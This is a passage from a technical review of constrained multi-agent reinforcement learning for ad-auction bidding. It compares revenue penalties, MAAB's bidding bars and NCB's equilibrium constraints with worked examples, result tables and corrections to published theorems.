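Another option is to train agents to respond to many values of λ and choose the value later. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) does this for buildings that share an electricity grid. When agents were trained with fixed weights instead, only 7 of 414 pairs of weights kept consumption within the limit without leaving a growing backlog of unmet demand. Agents that received λ as an input, and agreed on its value with their neighbours while running, stayed within the limit in all ten trials.

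When the agents did not share their values of λ, they obeyed the grid limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. Bidding agents could likewise satisfy a revenue ratio just by letting GMV fall, as in the two-slot example. The successful result is harder to transfer, because the method assumes that one agent's actions do not affect another's situation, whereas in an auction one agent's bid can set the price another pays.

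*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains once, then varies the multipliers (λ) and records the main objective and the constrained quantity at each value to show the designer's range of choices. A platform could use this method to see how much GMV it would give up for each increase in revenue before setting a revenue floor.

### Enforcing a limit after training

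Even a well-chosen multiplier controls only the average violation of a constraint. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) study mobile networks in which base stations have energy budgets and users have a limited number of switches between stations. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average violation over K rounds of training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound, but the bound does not limit the violation on any particular day.

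They also test virtual queues, which raise the penalty for a violation during the day as the excess builds up. For a revenue constraint, the queue would add up the amount by which payments fall short of η times GMV. With η at 0.4, a free slot worth 10 would add 4 to the queue, raising the penalty for further shortfalls. But the queue starts at zero, so the first shortfalls incur little penalty. Jeong and colleagues found that this delay led to poor pacing when budgets were tight, and that scaling up the penalty reduced the problem considerably.

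Neither method guarantees that a budget holds every time. To guarantee this, Jeong and colleagues block forbidden actions while the system is running. A base station without enough energy has to switch off, and a user with no switches left has to stay with the same station. The difference between blocking and penalising can be large. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller with a hard override had no violations by construction, while one trained with an adjustable penalty had a violation rate of 35.40% on a simulated drone. Those controllers worked alone, so the comparison doesn't cover the complications of having several agents.

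A revenue floor is harder to enforce this way than a budget. An advertiser can always stay within its budget by not bidding, but no similar rule can guarantee a minimum total revenue. If payments are 30 short of the floor an hour before midnight, the remaining auctions may not be worth enough to cover the gap. A run-time rule is more reliable when it applies to each auction, like the minimum price in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. A minimum price can guarantee that no slot sells for less, but not that enough slots sell.

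Such a rule does not have to make the agents worse at their task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with every action passing through a safety filter and still reach the best performance possible within the limit. If the limit is badly chosen, that best performance might still be poor.

The platform must keep the filter on after training. If the filter raises every losing bid below 4 to 4, B's agent has no reason to learn to bid 4, because A pays 4 whether B bids 4 or nothing. The price can then drop to zero if the platform removes the filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the guarantee covers the filtered action, not the agent behind it.

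Jeong and colleagues deal with this by switching the block off during training, so that agents experience the penalty for violations, and switching it back on when the agents are in use. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a central filter instead prevents collisions during training while the agents learn to imitate its corrections, so that they can later act without it. With this approach, B's agent would learn to bid 4 itself. But agents may imitate the filter imperfectly, especially in situations that training did not cover, so a platform that removed the filter would lose the guarantee.

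MACG's hard limit, the range of 0.7 to 1.3, is built into the networks, so it applies to every bid they make on the live site. The revenue penalty is soft and applies only during training in the simulator. If advertisers, budgets or shoppers change overnight, the next day's payments can move away from OCPC's level, and the published program has no check on total revenue that would correct them before the next round of training.

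## Minimum bids set by opposing agents during training

The revenue penalty in MACG pulls payments towards the level they reached under Alibaba's older bidding method. MAAB, the system that Wen and colleagues built, makes low bids less attractive by changing what the agents earn during training, without setting a target for payments. It divides the total reward among the agents according to their bids, so even a losing agent has a reason to bid higher. It also pairs each bidding agent with a bar agent, an opponent that sets a minimum bid and cancels the bidding agent's reward if the bid falls short.

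### Dividing the reward by bid

Suppose A and B bid for a slot and A wins it, which adds 10 to social welfare. A fully shared reward would pay 10 to each agent. MAAB pays out the 10 only once and splits it, with agent i receiving the share

exp(bᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ / τ)

where bᵢ is its bid and τ is a setting called the temperature. This is the softmax formula, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The table shows the split if A bids 5 and B bids 3.

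| Temperature τ | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At a temperature near zero, the highest bidder takes everything, as it would with individual rewards. At a very high temperature, each agent gets half of the total. Halving every reward doesn't change which bids earn the most, so the agents should behave as they would under a fully shared reward, where each gets the whole total.

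At intermediate temperatures, a losing agent gains by bidding more. If A bids 5 and τ is 4, B's reward rises from 2.7 to 4.4 when B raises its losing bid from 1 to 4, and the price A pays rises from 1 to 4. With a fully shared reward, B's agent would receive 10 in both cases and have no reason to prefer either bid. Splitting the reward therefore discourages bid suppression, at least in a single auction. Over a series of auctions, low prices still help budgets last longer, which can raise the total reward that the agents divide.

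### What the two-agent theorem says

Wen and colleagues call two agents cooperative if the agent whose advertiser values the slot more makes the higher bid, and competitive otherwise. Their theorem gives the temperature at which an agent with the lower value should start to cooperate. Let the values be v₁ and v₂, with v₁ the larger, and let bids range from b_min to b_max. If v₁ is at least twice v₂, the theorem predicts cooperation at any temperature above zero. Otherwise, the published condition for cooperation is

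τ ≥ log(2v₂/v₁ − 1) / (b_min − b_max)

For values of 10 and 8 and bids from 0 to 5, the right-hand side is log(0.6) / (−5), or about 0.10.

The proof, however, leads to a different number. It compares the best that B can hope for as the loser with the best it can hope for as the winner. As the loser, B does best if both agents bid the same amount and A gets the slot, which gives B half of 10, or 5. As the winner, B does best if it bids 5 and A bids 0, which gives it

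8 / (1 + exp(−5/τ))

At a temperature of 0.10, this expression is almost exactly 8, so B does better by winning and the agents compete. It falls to 5 only at a temperature of 5 / 0.51, or about 9.8. The published condition inverts this fraction. The error is easiest to see when the two values are nearly equal, such as 10 and 9.9. The team then loses almost nothing if B's agent takes the slot, so only a high temperature should make that agent hold back. The published formula puts the threshold at 0.004, whereas the corrected one puts it at about 250.

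Wen and colleagues used bids from 0 to 5 and a temperature of 4 in their experiments. With these settings, the corrected condition predicts cooperation if B's value is below about 64% of A's. The auction with values of 10 and 6 would therefore count as cooperative, and the one with values of 10 and 8 as competitive.

Even the corrected threshold predicts behaviour poorly, because the proof in effect assumes that B chooses both bids. B's best result as the winner requires A to bid 0, but A does best by bidding 5 whatever B does, because A's share grows with its own bid and the total is larger when A wins. Suppose that A bids 5, that bids move in steps of 0.25 as in the experiments, and that a random draw settles ties. At a temperature of 4, B earns 4.5 on average by tying at 5, and 4.84 by bidding 4.75 and losing. B therefore cooperates, although the theorem classes this case as competitive,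 and it would do so at any temperature above about 1.25.

The price in that auction is 4.75, close to the highest possible. The theorem defines cooperation only as the right bidder winning, so prices can be high even when agents cooperate. The theorem supports the general idea that higher temperatures favour cooperation, but a platform could not use it to choose a temperature. It also covers only a single auction without budgets, so it leaves out the agents' main reason to bid low.

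### An opponent for each bidder

MAAB needs bar agents because the bidding agents have budgets. Wen and colleagues had seen cooperative agents bid low to save money in their two-agent market, and they expected partly cooperative agents to do the same to some extent.

Each bidding agent has its own bar agent, which receives the same observations. In every training auction, the bidding agent makes a bid and, at the same time, the bar agent sets a minimum for that bid, called the bidding bar. The auction receives only the bids. If the bid reaches the bar, the bidding agent keeps its share of the reward, and the bar agent earns the price that the winner of the auction pays. If the bid is below the bar, both earn nothing. Wen and colleagues call this rule the bar gate.

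A bar agent earns the auction's payment even if its own bidder loses. This matters because the losing bid sets the price. The table shows an auction in which A wins with a bid of 5, B bids 3, and the temperature is 4.

| B's bar | B's bidding agent earns | B's bar agent earns | A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows why the bars don't rise without limit. When the bar is at 4, the platform still collects 3, but B's bar agent earns none of it. The bar agent can recover its reward by lowering the bar to 3, or the bidding agent can recover its own by bidding 4, which would earn it 4.4 and the bar agent 4. If the bar agent earned the payment even when the bar wasn't met, it would receive 3 in every row and lose nothing by setting an impossible bar. Wen and colleagues expected such a reward to produce extremely high bars and reduce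 welfare.

They describe training as a contest in which the bars gradually rise and the bids gradually fall until they meet. They don't prove that this happens, and their argument seems to have a gap. In the first two rows of the table, B's bar agent earns 3 whether its bar is 0 or 3. For any given bid, a higher bar either leaves the bar agent's reward unchanged or cuts it to zero. Raising the bar helps the bar agent only later, if the bidding agent learns from it to bid more. But Q-learning credits an action only for its reward and the situation that follows, and the bar doesn't affect the budget, the next slot or the time left.

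Random exploration may supply some of the missing pressure. If the bar agents start by choosing at random among the 21 possible bars, a bid of 1 clears five of them and a bid of 4 clears 17, so the bidding agents would learn early that higher bids are safer. There is also some direct evidence that the bars adapt. In one episode that Wen and colleagues plotted from the two-agent market, each bar stayed below its agent's bid and peaked and dipped at about the same times as the bid. However, they chose this episode as an illustration, and they leave faster convergence of the bar agents to future work.

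### Why the bars disappear after training

Once training ends, the platform removes the bar agents and runs only the bidding agents. Unlike a reserve price, this method doesn't require the platform to change the auction's rules.

The protection can last after the bars are removed because a bar, unlike a safety filter, never corrects a bid. A bar of 4 lets a bid of 1 go through but gives the agent no reward for it, so the agent has to learn to bid 4 itself. However, this learned behaviour may fail if budgets or rivals change in a way that is new to the agent, and nothing on the live site would then keep its bid up until the next round of training.

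### From two agents to millions of advertisers

Like MACG, MAAB groups advertisers by goal, because most of them win too rarely to train agents of their own. It has just three bidding agents, one each for clicks, sales and cart additions, and three bar agents to match. Each bidding agent sees its group's average budget and average slot value, and chooses an average bid. In training, each advertiser in the group then bids

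average bid × (its own value / average value)

with the ratio capped at 3. If the average bid is 2, an advertiser that values the slot at half the group's average bids 1, and one that values it at ten times the average bids 6.

This makes training practical but weakens the bars, because the gate compares the bar with the group's average bid. An average bid of 2 clears a bar of 2 even when many advertisers in the group bid less. If one of them bids 1 and is the runner-up, the price is 1, assuming equal click rates.

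Other researchers at Alibaba, including four who had worked on MAAB, later criticised this simplification. Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* that methods with a few coarse groups leave out competition within each group and lack proof that the agents will reach an equilibrium. In their benchmark, MAAB again produced more welfare and less revenue than agents trained one at a time.

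### How much revenue came back

The main offline test replayed six hours of Alibaba's search-ad auctions from November 18, 2020, with nearly 400 ads competing for each slot. Wen and colleagues trained the agents on a random sample of one impression in 150 and drew the test data the same way. They set budgets at a quarter of what the agents would have paid at their highest bids. In the version with unequal budgets, the agents seeking clicks had three times the budget of those seeking sales.

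The table shows averages and standard deviations over three training runs. Competitive agents had individual rewards, and cooperative agents had a fully shared one. For the last row, the researchers trained each agent as though the other agents still used hand-set bids, then ran the agents together.

| Agents | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets |
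|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 104.1 ± 0.8 | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 99.6 ± 0.6 |
| Cooperative | 66.9 ± 10.2 | 104.3 ± 2.3 | 52.9 ± 12.4 | 103.0 ± 2.4 |
| MAAB | 80.6 ± 3.2 | 105.3 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.6 | 103.4 ± 0.7 |
| Trained one at a time | 68.3 ± 6.7 | 101.0 ± 2.5 | 75.5 ± 5.2 | 97.0 ± 2.3 |

With equal budgets, cooperation reduced platform revenue by 19.9, and MAAB recovered 13.7 of that, or about 69%. With unequal budgets, it recovered 16.1 of 32.1, or about 50%. These percentages are rough because revenue under cooperative agents varied widely between runs. Shifting the cooperative average by one standard error in either direction gives a range of about 55% to 76% for equal budgets and about 36% to 59% for unequal budgets. Revenue also varied less under MAAB, with a standard deviation less than a third of that under full cooperation.

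MAAB increased welfare over competitive agents by 3.8 points when budgets were unequal and by 1.2 points when they were equal, though the smaller gain was no more than the variation between runs. The platform also lost more revenue with unequal budgets, earning 19% less than it did with competitive agents, compared with 7% less when budgets were equal.

The advertisers shared the larger gain unevenly. Compared with competition, the sales seekers, who had the smallest budget, won about 15% more value, and the cart seekers won 10% more. The click seekers, who had the largest budget, won 11% less. A shared objective should have this effect because it limits the advantage of large budgets.

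The last row of the table shows that low revenue does not require cooperation. With equal budgets, the agents trained one at a time paid hardly more than the cooperative agents, although each pursued only its own advertiser's goal. They had trained against the low hand-set bids, so they had probably learned bids suited to cheap slots. Overbidding probably raised the competitive agents' revenue, so a platform shouldn't necessarily aim to match it.

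### Separating the bars from the temperature

MAAB's recoveries of 69% and 50% reflect the combined effect of minimum bids and a temperature of 4. Wen and colleagues also tested the temperature without minimum bids, using unequal budgets and a shorter training period. Revenue was 79.3 with competitive agents, 57.5 with fully cooperative ones and 74.8 at a temperature of 2, so a moderate temperature alone recovered about 79% of the revenue lost under full cooperation. Welfare at that temperature was 101.2, compared with 99.6 under competition and about 102 under full cooperation.

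The difference in training time prevents a direct comparison with MAAB's 50%. Still, a platform concerned mainly with revenue might do as well by lowering the temperature as by adding bars. The higher temperature improves welfare, which reached 103.1 at a temperature of 4 without bars. Adding bars lets the platform keep that temperature while losing less revenue.

A further experiment isolated the effect of the bars. All the agents shared rewards at the same temperature and had twice the budget used in the main test, so low bids could hurt the platform more. Some agents had no bars, some had one fixed bar for every auction, and some had the adaptive bars of the full system.

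| Bars | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 ± 3.3 | 99.6 ± 18.2 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 ± 1.4 | 114.3 ± 17.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 164.9 ± 1.3 |
| Adaptive | 103.9 ± 1.2 | 134.6 ± 8.2 |

Adaptive bars raised revenue by 35% compared with no bars and left welfare almost unchanged. This is the best evidence that the bars themselves recover part of the revenue lost when agents cooperate. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss they recover, because it had no competitive agents for comparison.

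The fixed bar of 4 raised revenue by 66% but reduced welfare by 4.5%. With a bar that high, agents can earn a reward only by choosing one of the five bids from 4 to 5, which limits how well their bids can show which advertiser values a slot most. Agents also spend their budgets on slots that would be better left to others.

The case for adaptive bars over fixed ones is weaker, because Wen and colleagues tried only two fixed levels. If revenue and welfare changed linearly between those levels, a fixed bar of about 2.2 would match the adaptive bars' revenue, with welfare of 102.4. The adaptive bars' welfare was 103.9, and the 1.5-point difference is only slightly more than their standard deviation. A platform could easily test a few more fixed bars before training a second set of agents. But a fixed bar would need retuning whenever bids or budgets changed, while bar agents can in principle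 adjust by themselves.

Independent evidence is scarce. Tang and Yu's *Competitive-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Auction-based Federated Learning* applied the same design to a different market, in which organisations bid for data owners to train a shared model without handing over their data. Across six datasets, welfare was 12.2% higher on average than with the best alternative. Revenue was the highest on four of the datasets and slightly below the best on the other two. None of the alternatives used shared rewards without bars, so reward sharing alone could explain these gains. Yang and colleagues, whose simulator uses a minimum price instead, left learned bars to future work.

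### Five days on Taobao

From January 30 to February 3, 2021, Wen and colleagues compared MAAB with competitive agents on 1% of Taobao's display ad traffic. They updated both sets of agents every two hours. MAAB achieved 104.6% of the competitive agents' welfare and 96.1% of their revenue.

All three groups of advertisers won more value this time: 4.8% more for click seekers, 4.4% for sales seekers and 4.9% for cart seekers. Since the advertisers also paid less in total, they received about 9% more value for each unit of spending. The platform lost 3.9% of its revenue, much less than the 7% and 19% in the replays. But Wen and colleagues do not report how much the results varied from day to day, so it is hard to tell how stable these differences are.

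The live test had no fully cooperative agents and none without bars, so it measures how much revenue the whole system lost relative to competition, but not how much the bars saved. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how advertisers respond. To make up for it, they would have to spend about 4.1% more, for example by raising their budgets after seeing better results. Five days on 1% of the traffic would be too little to show such a response.

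## Requiring an equilibrium instead of a revenue floor

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Mou and colleagues propose Nash Equilibrium Constrained Bidding (NCB). It looks for sets of bids from which no agent could win more value by changing only its own bids, then picks the set with the highest welfare. MACG penalises changes in revenue, and MAAB withholds rewards from agents that bid too low, but NCB does neither. It has no revenue floor because Mou and colleagues expect agents in equilibrium to spend their whole budgets anyway.

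### Spend the budget or bid the maximum

In NCB, each agent multiplies its advertiser's value for every slot by one number, the bidding factor αᵢ. The factor cannot exceed a maximum, M. Since agents care only about the value they win, each should raise its factor until it has spent its budget or reached M. Mou and colleagues write this as

Cᵢ(αᵢ) = min(Bᵢ, Cᵢ(M))

where Cᵢ(α) is what agent i pays at factor α, given everyone else's bids, and Bᵢ is its budget.

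This condition is stricter than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows a price of 0.01 in the auction between A and B. If both have ample budgets and M is 1, NCB requires B to bid its full value of 6 even though it loses, so A pays 6. Revenue is safe in this auction because the rule makes the losing bidder bid high. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rule with a maximum factor of 1 and calls the result a pacing equilibrium.

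Mou and colleagues justify the rule by making the auction slightly random. Each bid wins with a probability given by the softmax formula that MAAB uses to split rewards, so B always gains a little by bidding more. With a temperature of 1 and A bidding 10, B wins 1.8% of the time if it bids 6 and about 0.005% if it bids 0.01. At the low temperatures they have in mind, the gain would be too small for an agent to discover by trial and error. NCB avoids this by imposing the condition directly when it calculates the bids.

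The condition can reduce welfare when budgets are tight. In the two-slot example, where only A's budget of 6 is tight, B bids its full values of 6 and 2 if M is 1. A values each slot at 10, but winning both would cost 8, so it lowers its factor to 0.6 and ties with B for the first. If each slot stands for many identical showings, A can spend its whole budget on two-thirds of the first kind and all of the second. B pays 2 for the remaining third of the first kind.

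| Outcome | Total value V | Revenue P |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, B bids zero | 20 | 0 |
| Equilibrium with M = 1 | 18.7 | 8 |
| Equilibrium with M = 2 | 16.7 | 16 |

With M at 1, giving up 1.3 of value brings the platform 8 in revenue. With M at 2, B bids 12 and 4 and pays 10 for showings worth 5 to it. So when some advertisers have money to spare, a platform that chooses M also chooses how much they pay.

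### Two equilibria with the same revenue

Mou and colleagues illustrate the choice between two equilibria with an example in which three advertisers compete for ten slots. In both equilibria, all three spend their whole budgets.

| Advertiser | Budget and payment | Value in equilibrium 1 | Value in equilibrium 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 9.56 | 17.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
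| Total | 17.55 | 36.5 | 38.4 |

Much of the difference comes from the eighth slot, which is worth 4.92 to advertiser 1 and 2.55 to advertiser 2. In equilibrium 1, advertiser 2 has a factor of 1.29 and bids 3.29, while advertiser 1 has a factor of 0.66 and bids 3.27. Advertiser 2 wins the slot slightly more than half the time. In equilibrium 2, advertiser 2 has a factor of 0.86 and advertiser 1 has a factor of 1.02, and advertiser 1 always wins. Either equilibrium can persist because an advertiser with a high factor raises the prices its rival pays, and the rival's low bids keep that advertiser's prices low.

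NCB should choose equilibrium 2, which has 5.2% more welfare, but advertiser 2 would then get 17% less value for the same money. MACG's formal problem includes a minimum result for each advertiser, while NCB has no such minimum.

### How NCB searches

For each agent, let x be its unspent budget, Bᵢ − Cᵢ, and let y be M − αᵢ, the amount by which it could still raise its factor. The agent meets the condition if neither number is negative and at least one is zero. Methods that improve bids in small steps work best with smooth formulas, so Mou and colleagues replace this either-or rule with

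hᵢ = x + y − √(x² + y² + ε) = 0

where ε is a tiny number, such as one in a million. Ignoring ε, an agent with x = 3 and y = 4 has h = 7 − 5 = 2, which means that it is bidding too little. If it spends its whole budget, x is 0 and so is h. If it overspends by 3, h is 1 − 5 = −4.

The program then looks for the factors that maximise

Σᵢ Rᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢhᵢ − (ρ/2) Σᵢ hᵢ²

where Rᵢ is the value that agent i wins. This combines learned multipliers, λᵢ, with a fixed penalty weight, ρ. The program adjusts all the factors until the total stops improving, updates each multiplier in proportion to h, and repeats.

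Mou and colleagues prove that if this process settles, the result satisfies the constraints and the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. A local optimum also satisfies these conditions, so the result may not be the best equilibrium. To prove that the process settles, they assume, among other things, that each agent's spending responds more to its own factor than to all the other agents' factors combined.

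If that assumption holds throughout, however, there is only one equilibrium to choose. If there were two, the agent whose factor differed most between them would have a factor below M in one, so it would already be spending its whole budget there. At its higher factor it would spend more, because the other agents' changes could not outweigh its own, and it would exceed its budget. The two therefore cannot both be equilibria, and the three-advertiser example must violate the assumption.

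In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) prove a closely related result for ordinary second-price auctions. Under a similar condition, the equilibrium is unique and simple pacing methods reach it. In their model, having enough comparable rivals for each type of slot is sufficient. They warn that pacing may become unstable where one advertiser wins by a wide margin and pays a price set by a much weaker bidder, and low losing bids create that situation.

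When there are several equilibria, finding the best one can be extremely hard. Conitzer and colleagues proved that maximising either welfare or revenue over pacing equilibria is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for advertisers who set a minimum return on ad spend instead of a budget. Every equilibrium there achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare, but finding one guaranteed to achieve even slightly more than half of the best equilibrium's welfare is NP-hard. No efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best equilibrium's revenue. These are worst-case results, and real markets may be easier.

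### Whether spent budgets fix revenue

In the three-advertiser example, revenue equals the total of all budgets in both equilibria. Mou and colleagues say this is true of equilibria in general and call a separate revenue objective redundant. They are right if every advertiser spends its whole budget, since the platform then collects the same total whoever wins. But their condition also allows an agent to bid the maximum and leave some of its budget unspent. In the two-slot example with M at 1, revenue is 8 whether B has a budget of 10 or 1,000.

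Choosing the equilibrium with the highest welfare doesn't rule out low revenue. Conitzer and colleagues construct a market with four slots and three bidders with budgets of 1, 1 and 100. It has two equilibria, both with welfare of 399, but revenue is 102 in one and 3 in the other. The difference comes from a slot worth 100 to both bidder 1 and bidder 3. In the first equilibrium, bidder 1 has a factor of 1 and bids 100, so bidder 3 wins the tie and pays 100. In the second, bidder 1 has a factor of 0.01 and bids 1, so bidder 3 wins and pays 1.

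A platform that compared only welfare would have no reason to prefer 102 to 3. Letting bidder 3 use a higher factor would not help, because a winner's own bid doesn't affect its price. Such cases may be unusual, since Conitzer and colleagues rarely found more than one equilibrium in randomly generated markets. Still, a revenue objective could at least break ties between equilibria without reducing welfare.

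Approximate equilibria weaken the claim further. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) defines them by relaxing the rule that an agent with unspent money must bid the maximum. Agents can then bid below the maximum while leaving part of their budgets unspent. A platform with many advertisers will probably have to settle for some kind of approximation.

### The test with 1,000 agents

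A live platform cannot run NCB's full calculation, which requires knowing every slot in advance. Mou and colleagues instead train a neural network on past records, where the full calculation can find the right factors in hindsight. During bidding, the network uses the slots that have arrived so far to predict each agent's best factor for the remaining slots. It updates the factors 96 times per run.

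They tested it in the AuctionNet simulator with 1,000 agents and 70,000 slots, using ten random seeds. DCMAB is Jin and colleagues' system. The equilibrium-selection method is an earlier algorithm that ranks plans by welfare and checks whether they are equilibria. The fourth column shows the most value any single agent could gain by changing its factor, as a share of total welfare.

| Method | Welfare | Revenue | Largest gain by one agent | Compliance |
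|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained separately | 4,723 | 5,130 | 16.6% | – |
| MAAB | 4,880 | 4,855 | 15.7% | – |
| DCMAB | 4,762 | 5,009 | 13.8% | – |
| Equilibrium selection | 4,836 | 5,110 | 14.5% | – |
| NCB, ρ = 10 | 5,572 | 4,670 | 14.0% | 66% |
| NCB, ρ = 20 | 5,303 | 4,943 | 13.4% | 71% |
| NCB, ρ = 50 | 4,980 | 5,291 | 9.8% | 77% |
| NCB, ρ = 80 | 4,832 | 5,327 | 6.3% | 78% |
| NCB, ρ = 100 | 4,693 | 5,479 | 5.2% | 80% |

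Raising ρ from 10 to 100 cuts welfare by 16% and increases revenue by 17%. This moves NCB from the highest welfare and lowest revenue in the table to the lowest welfare and highest revenue. If revenue equalled total budgets, it would not change with ρ. A likely explanation is that a weak penalty lets the program hold some agents' bids down when this raises total value, as a shared reward does.

The best compromise is ρ = 50, where NCB beats all four other methods on both welfare and revenue. Its welfare is 2% higher than MAAB's, and its revenue is 9% higher. The welfare difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A platform could use ρ to balance welfare against revenue, but it would have to find the right value by experiment. Unlike η, ρ is not a direct setting for the revenue the platform requires.

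Even at ρ = 100, the bids are far from an equilibrium by the published measure. The average agent wins 0.1% of total welfare, so a gain of 5.2% equals what 52 average agents win. The measure may overstate the problem, because it lets an agent exceed its budget when it changes its factor.

The compliance figures are harder to interpret. Mou and colleagues define compliance as the share of runs that meet the equilibrium condition within 5%. With ten runs, that share could only be a multiple of 10%, but the figure for ρ = 10 is 66.18%, so they must have counted something else, perhaps individual agents. They also do not report total budgets, which would show how much money remained unspent.

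### Two bidders can gain where one cannot

In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder can gain by acting alone, but a coalition may still gain. Suppose X and Y each have a budget of 4. One slot is worth 10 to X and 8 to Y, and a second is worth 10 to Y and 8 to X. Each could also use one further slot, which is worth 6 to it and for which an outside advertiser bids 4 by hand.

In one equilibrium, X and Y both have a factor of 0.5. X wins its best slot with a bid of 5 and pays Y's bid of 4, which is X's whole budget. Y likewise wins its best slot and spends its whole budget of 4. The outside advertisers win the further slots and pay 3 for each. If X and Y stop bidding on each other's best slots, each wins its best slot for nothing and spends its 4 on a further slot.

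| | Equilibrium | X and Y cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Value that X wins | 10 | 16 |
| Value that Y wins | 10 | 16 |
| Payments by X and Y | 8 | 8 |
| Payments by outside advertisers | 6 | 0 |
| Platform revenue | 14 | 8 |

X could not achieve this alone, because lowering its bid for Y's best slot only makes that slot cheaper for Y. If the platform's software sets the bids, X and Y can still cooperate by changing their targeting so they no longer compete for the same shoppers. NCB would then calculate an equilibrium from the new settings without detecting the cooperation. X and Y spend their whole budgets in both cases, so checking their spending would not reveal the platform's 43% loss either.

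### A revenue guarantee for first-price auctions

Pacing equilibria offer a firmer guarantee when winners pay their own bids. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, study first-price auctions in which each bidder either spends its budget or has a pacing factor of 1. They prove that equilibrium revenue is at least half of the most any seller could collect without charging a buyer more than its budget or more than the goods are worth to it. This holds even if that seller could charge each buyer a different price for the same good.

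In one example, one buyer values a batch of showings at 10 and has a budget of 6, while another values it at 4 and has a budget of 4. A seller who can set separate prices sells 60% of the batch to the first buyer for 6 and the rest to the second for 1.6, a total of 7.6. In equilibrium, the first buyer, with a factor of 0.6, pays 6 for the whole batch, so the platform collects 79% of that total. In the worst case, no seller who charges everyone the same price can collect more than half of what a seller with separate prices would.

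The proof uses liquid welfare, which counts the value each buyer wins only up to its budget. A seller cannot collect more than this. In a first-price pacing equilibrium, revenue equals liquid welfare. A buyer that runs out of money pays its whole budget, and a buyer with money left has a pacing factor of 1 and pays its full value. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the equilibrium's liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum.

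Their argument allows for unspent budgets, but it does not apply to second-price auctions, where a buyer with a factor of 1 can pay far less than its value. In the worse of Conitzer and colleagues' two equilibria, liquid welfare is 102 and revenue is 3. A first-price pacing equilibrium is also efficient to compute and unique, so the platform does not have to choose among several. If campaigns start and end on different days, recalculating the equilibrium each day still guarantees a quarter of the revenue that a seller who knew every future campaign could collect.

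Both guarantees take the advertisers' stated values and budgets as given. If advertisers agree to understate them, the platform is guaranteed only half of a smaller amount. The platform also has to calculate the bids itself, because algorithms that learn separately, like those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, may bid well below the equilibrium.

### What PlatformBid measures

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, PlatformBid, gives some idea of how often budgets remain unspent. Each of its 48 advertisers has a budget and a target cost per conversion. The benchmark compares bidding programs in three situations: all advertisers use the same program, half use a new program and half an older one, or seven advertisers get double budgets to simulate a sales promotion.

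When all bidders used the same program and conversions were frequent, eight of the nine programs left part of the budgets unspent. The ninth, GAVE, spent everything but exceeded the target costs by 14% on average. Yang and colleagues' program, BidFlow, had the best overall score and spent 88% of the budgets. Limits on cost can therefore keep revenue below total budgets even when bidders are doing well by their own standards.

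PlatformBid measures conversions, the average share of budget spent and how well advertisers stay within their target costs. Although it is designed from the platform's point of view, its offline results do not include total revenue. The average share of budget spent is a poor substitute because it gives small advertisers the same weight as large ones. If one advertiser spends all of a budget of 10 and another spends half of a budget of 1,000, the average share is 75%, but the platform collects only about 50% of the combined budgets. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an advertiser could gain by changing its bids, so it cannot show how close a market is to equilibrium.

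It also doesn't measure how far agents would lower their bids without a minimum price, because every published run includes one. Yang and colleagues still suspect a low-price equilibrium in one test with rare conversions. Half of the advertisers used an older program, Decision Transformer, and the other half used a close variant. Those using the variant paid only 63% of their target cost on average and scored 43.9, while BidFlow scored 36.0 in the same role. Yang and colleagues argue that similar programs trained on the same data learn to bid low together.

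When they raised the minimum price from 80% to 85% of the recorded price, the variant's score fell to 25.8 and BidFlow's to 32.0. The reversal suggests that the variant had relied on cheap slots, but it does not show that the programs had learned to keep prices low together, since a higher minimum could hurt any cautious bidder. When they raised the minimum further to 90%, the average score across all advertisers fell from 24.4 to 20.7 with BidFlow but rose slightly, from 20.1 to 20.3, with the variant, which fits their explanation less well.

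PlatformBid also leaves out advertisers whose bids come from outside the platform's software. Yang and colleagues say that these advertisers are a small minority on platforms such as Kuaishou and are unlikely to change how bidding programs compare. They could still affect revenue, since their bids help keep prices up.

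## Bidders the platform does not train: coalitions, reserve prices and auction rules

Revenue floors, bidding bars and equilibrium conditions work by changing how the platform's own agents bid. They cannot change bids from advertising agencies, other companies' software or advertisers who set bids by hand. Training can teach the platform's agents how to respond to such bids, but it does not penalise outside bidders for bidding low or staying out of an auction.

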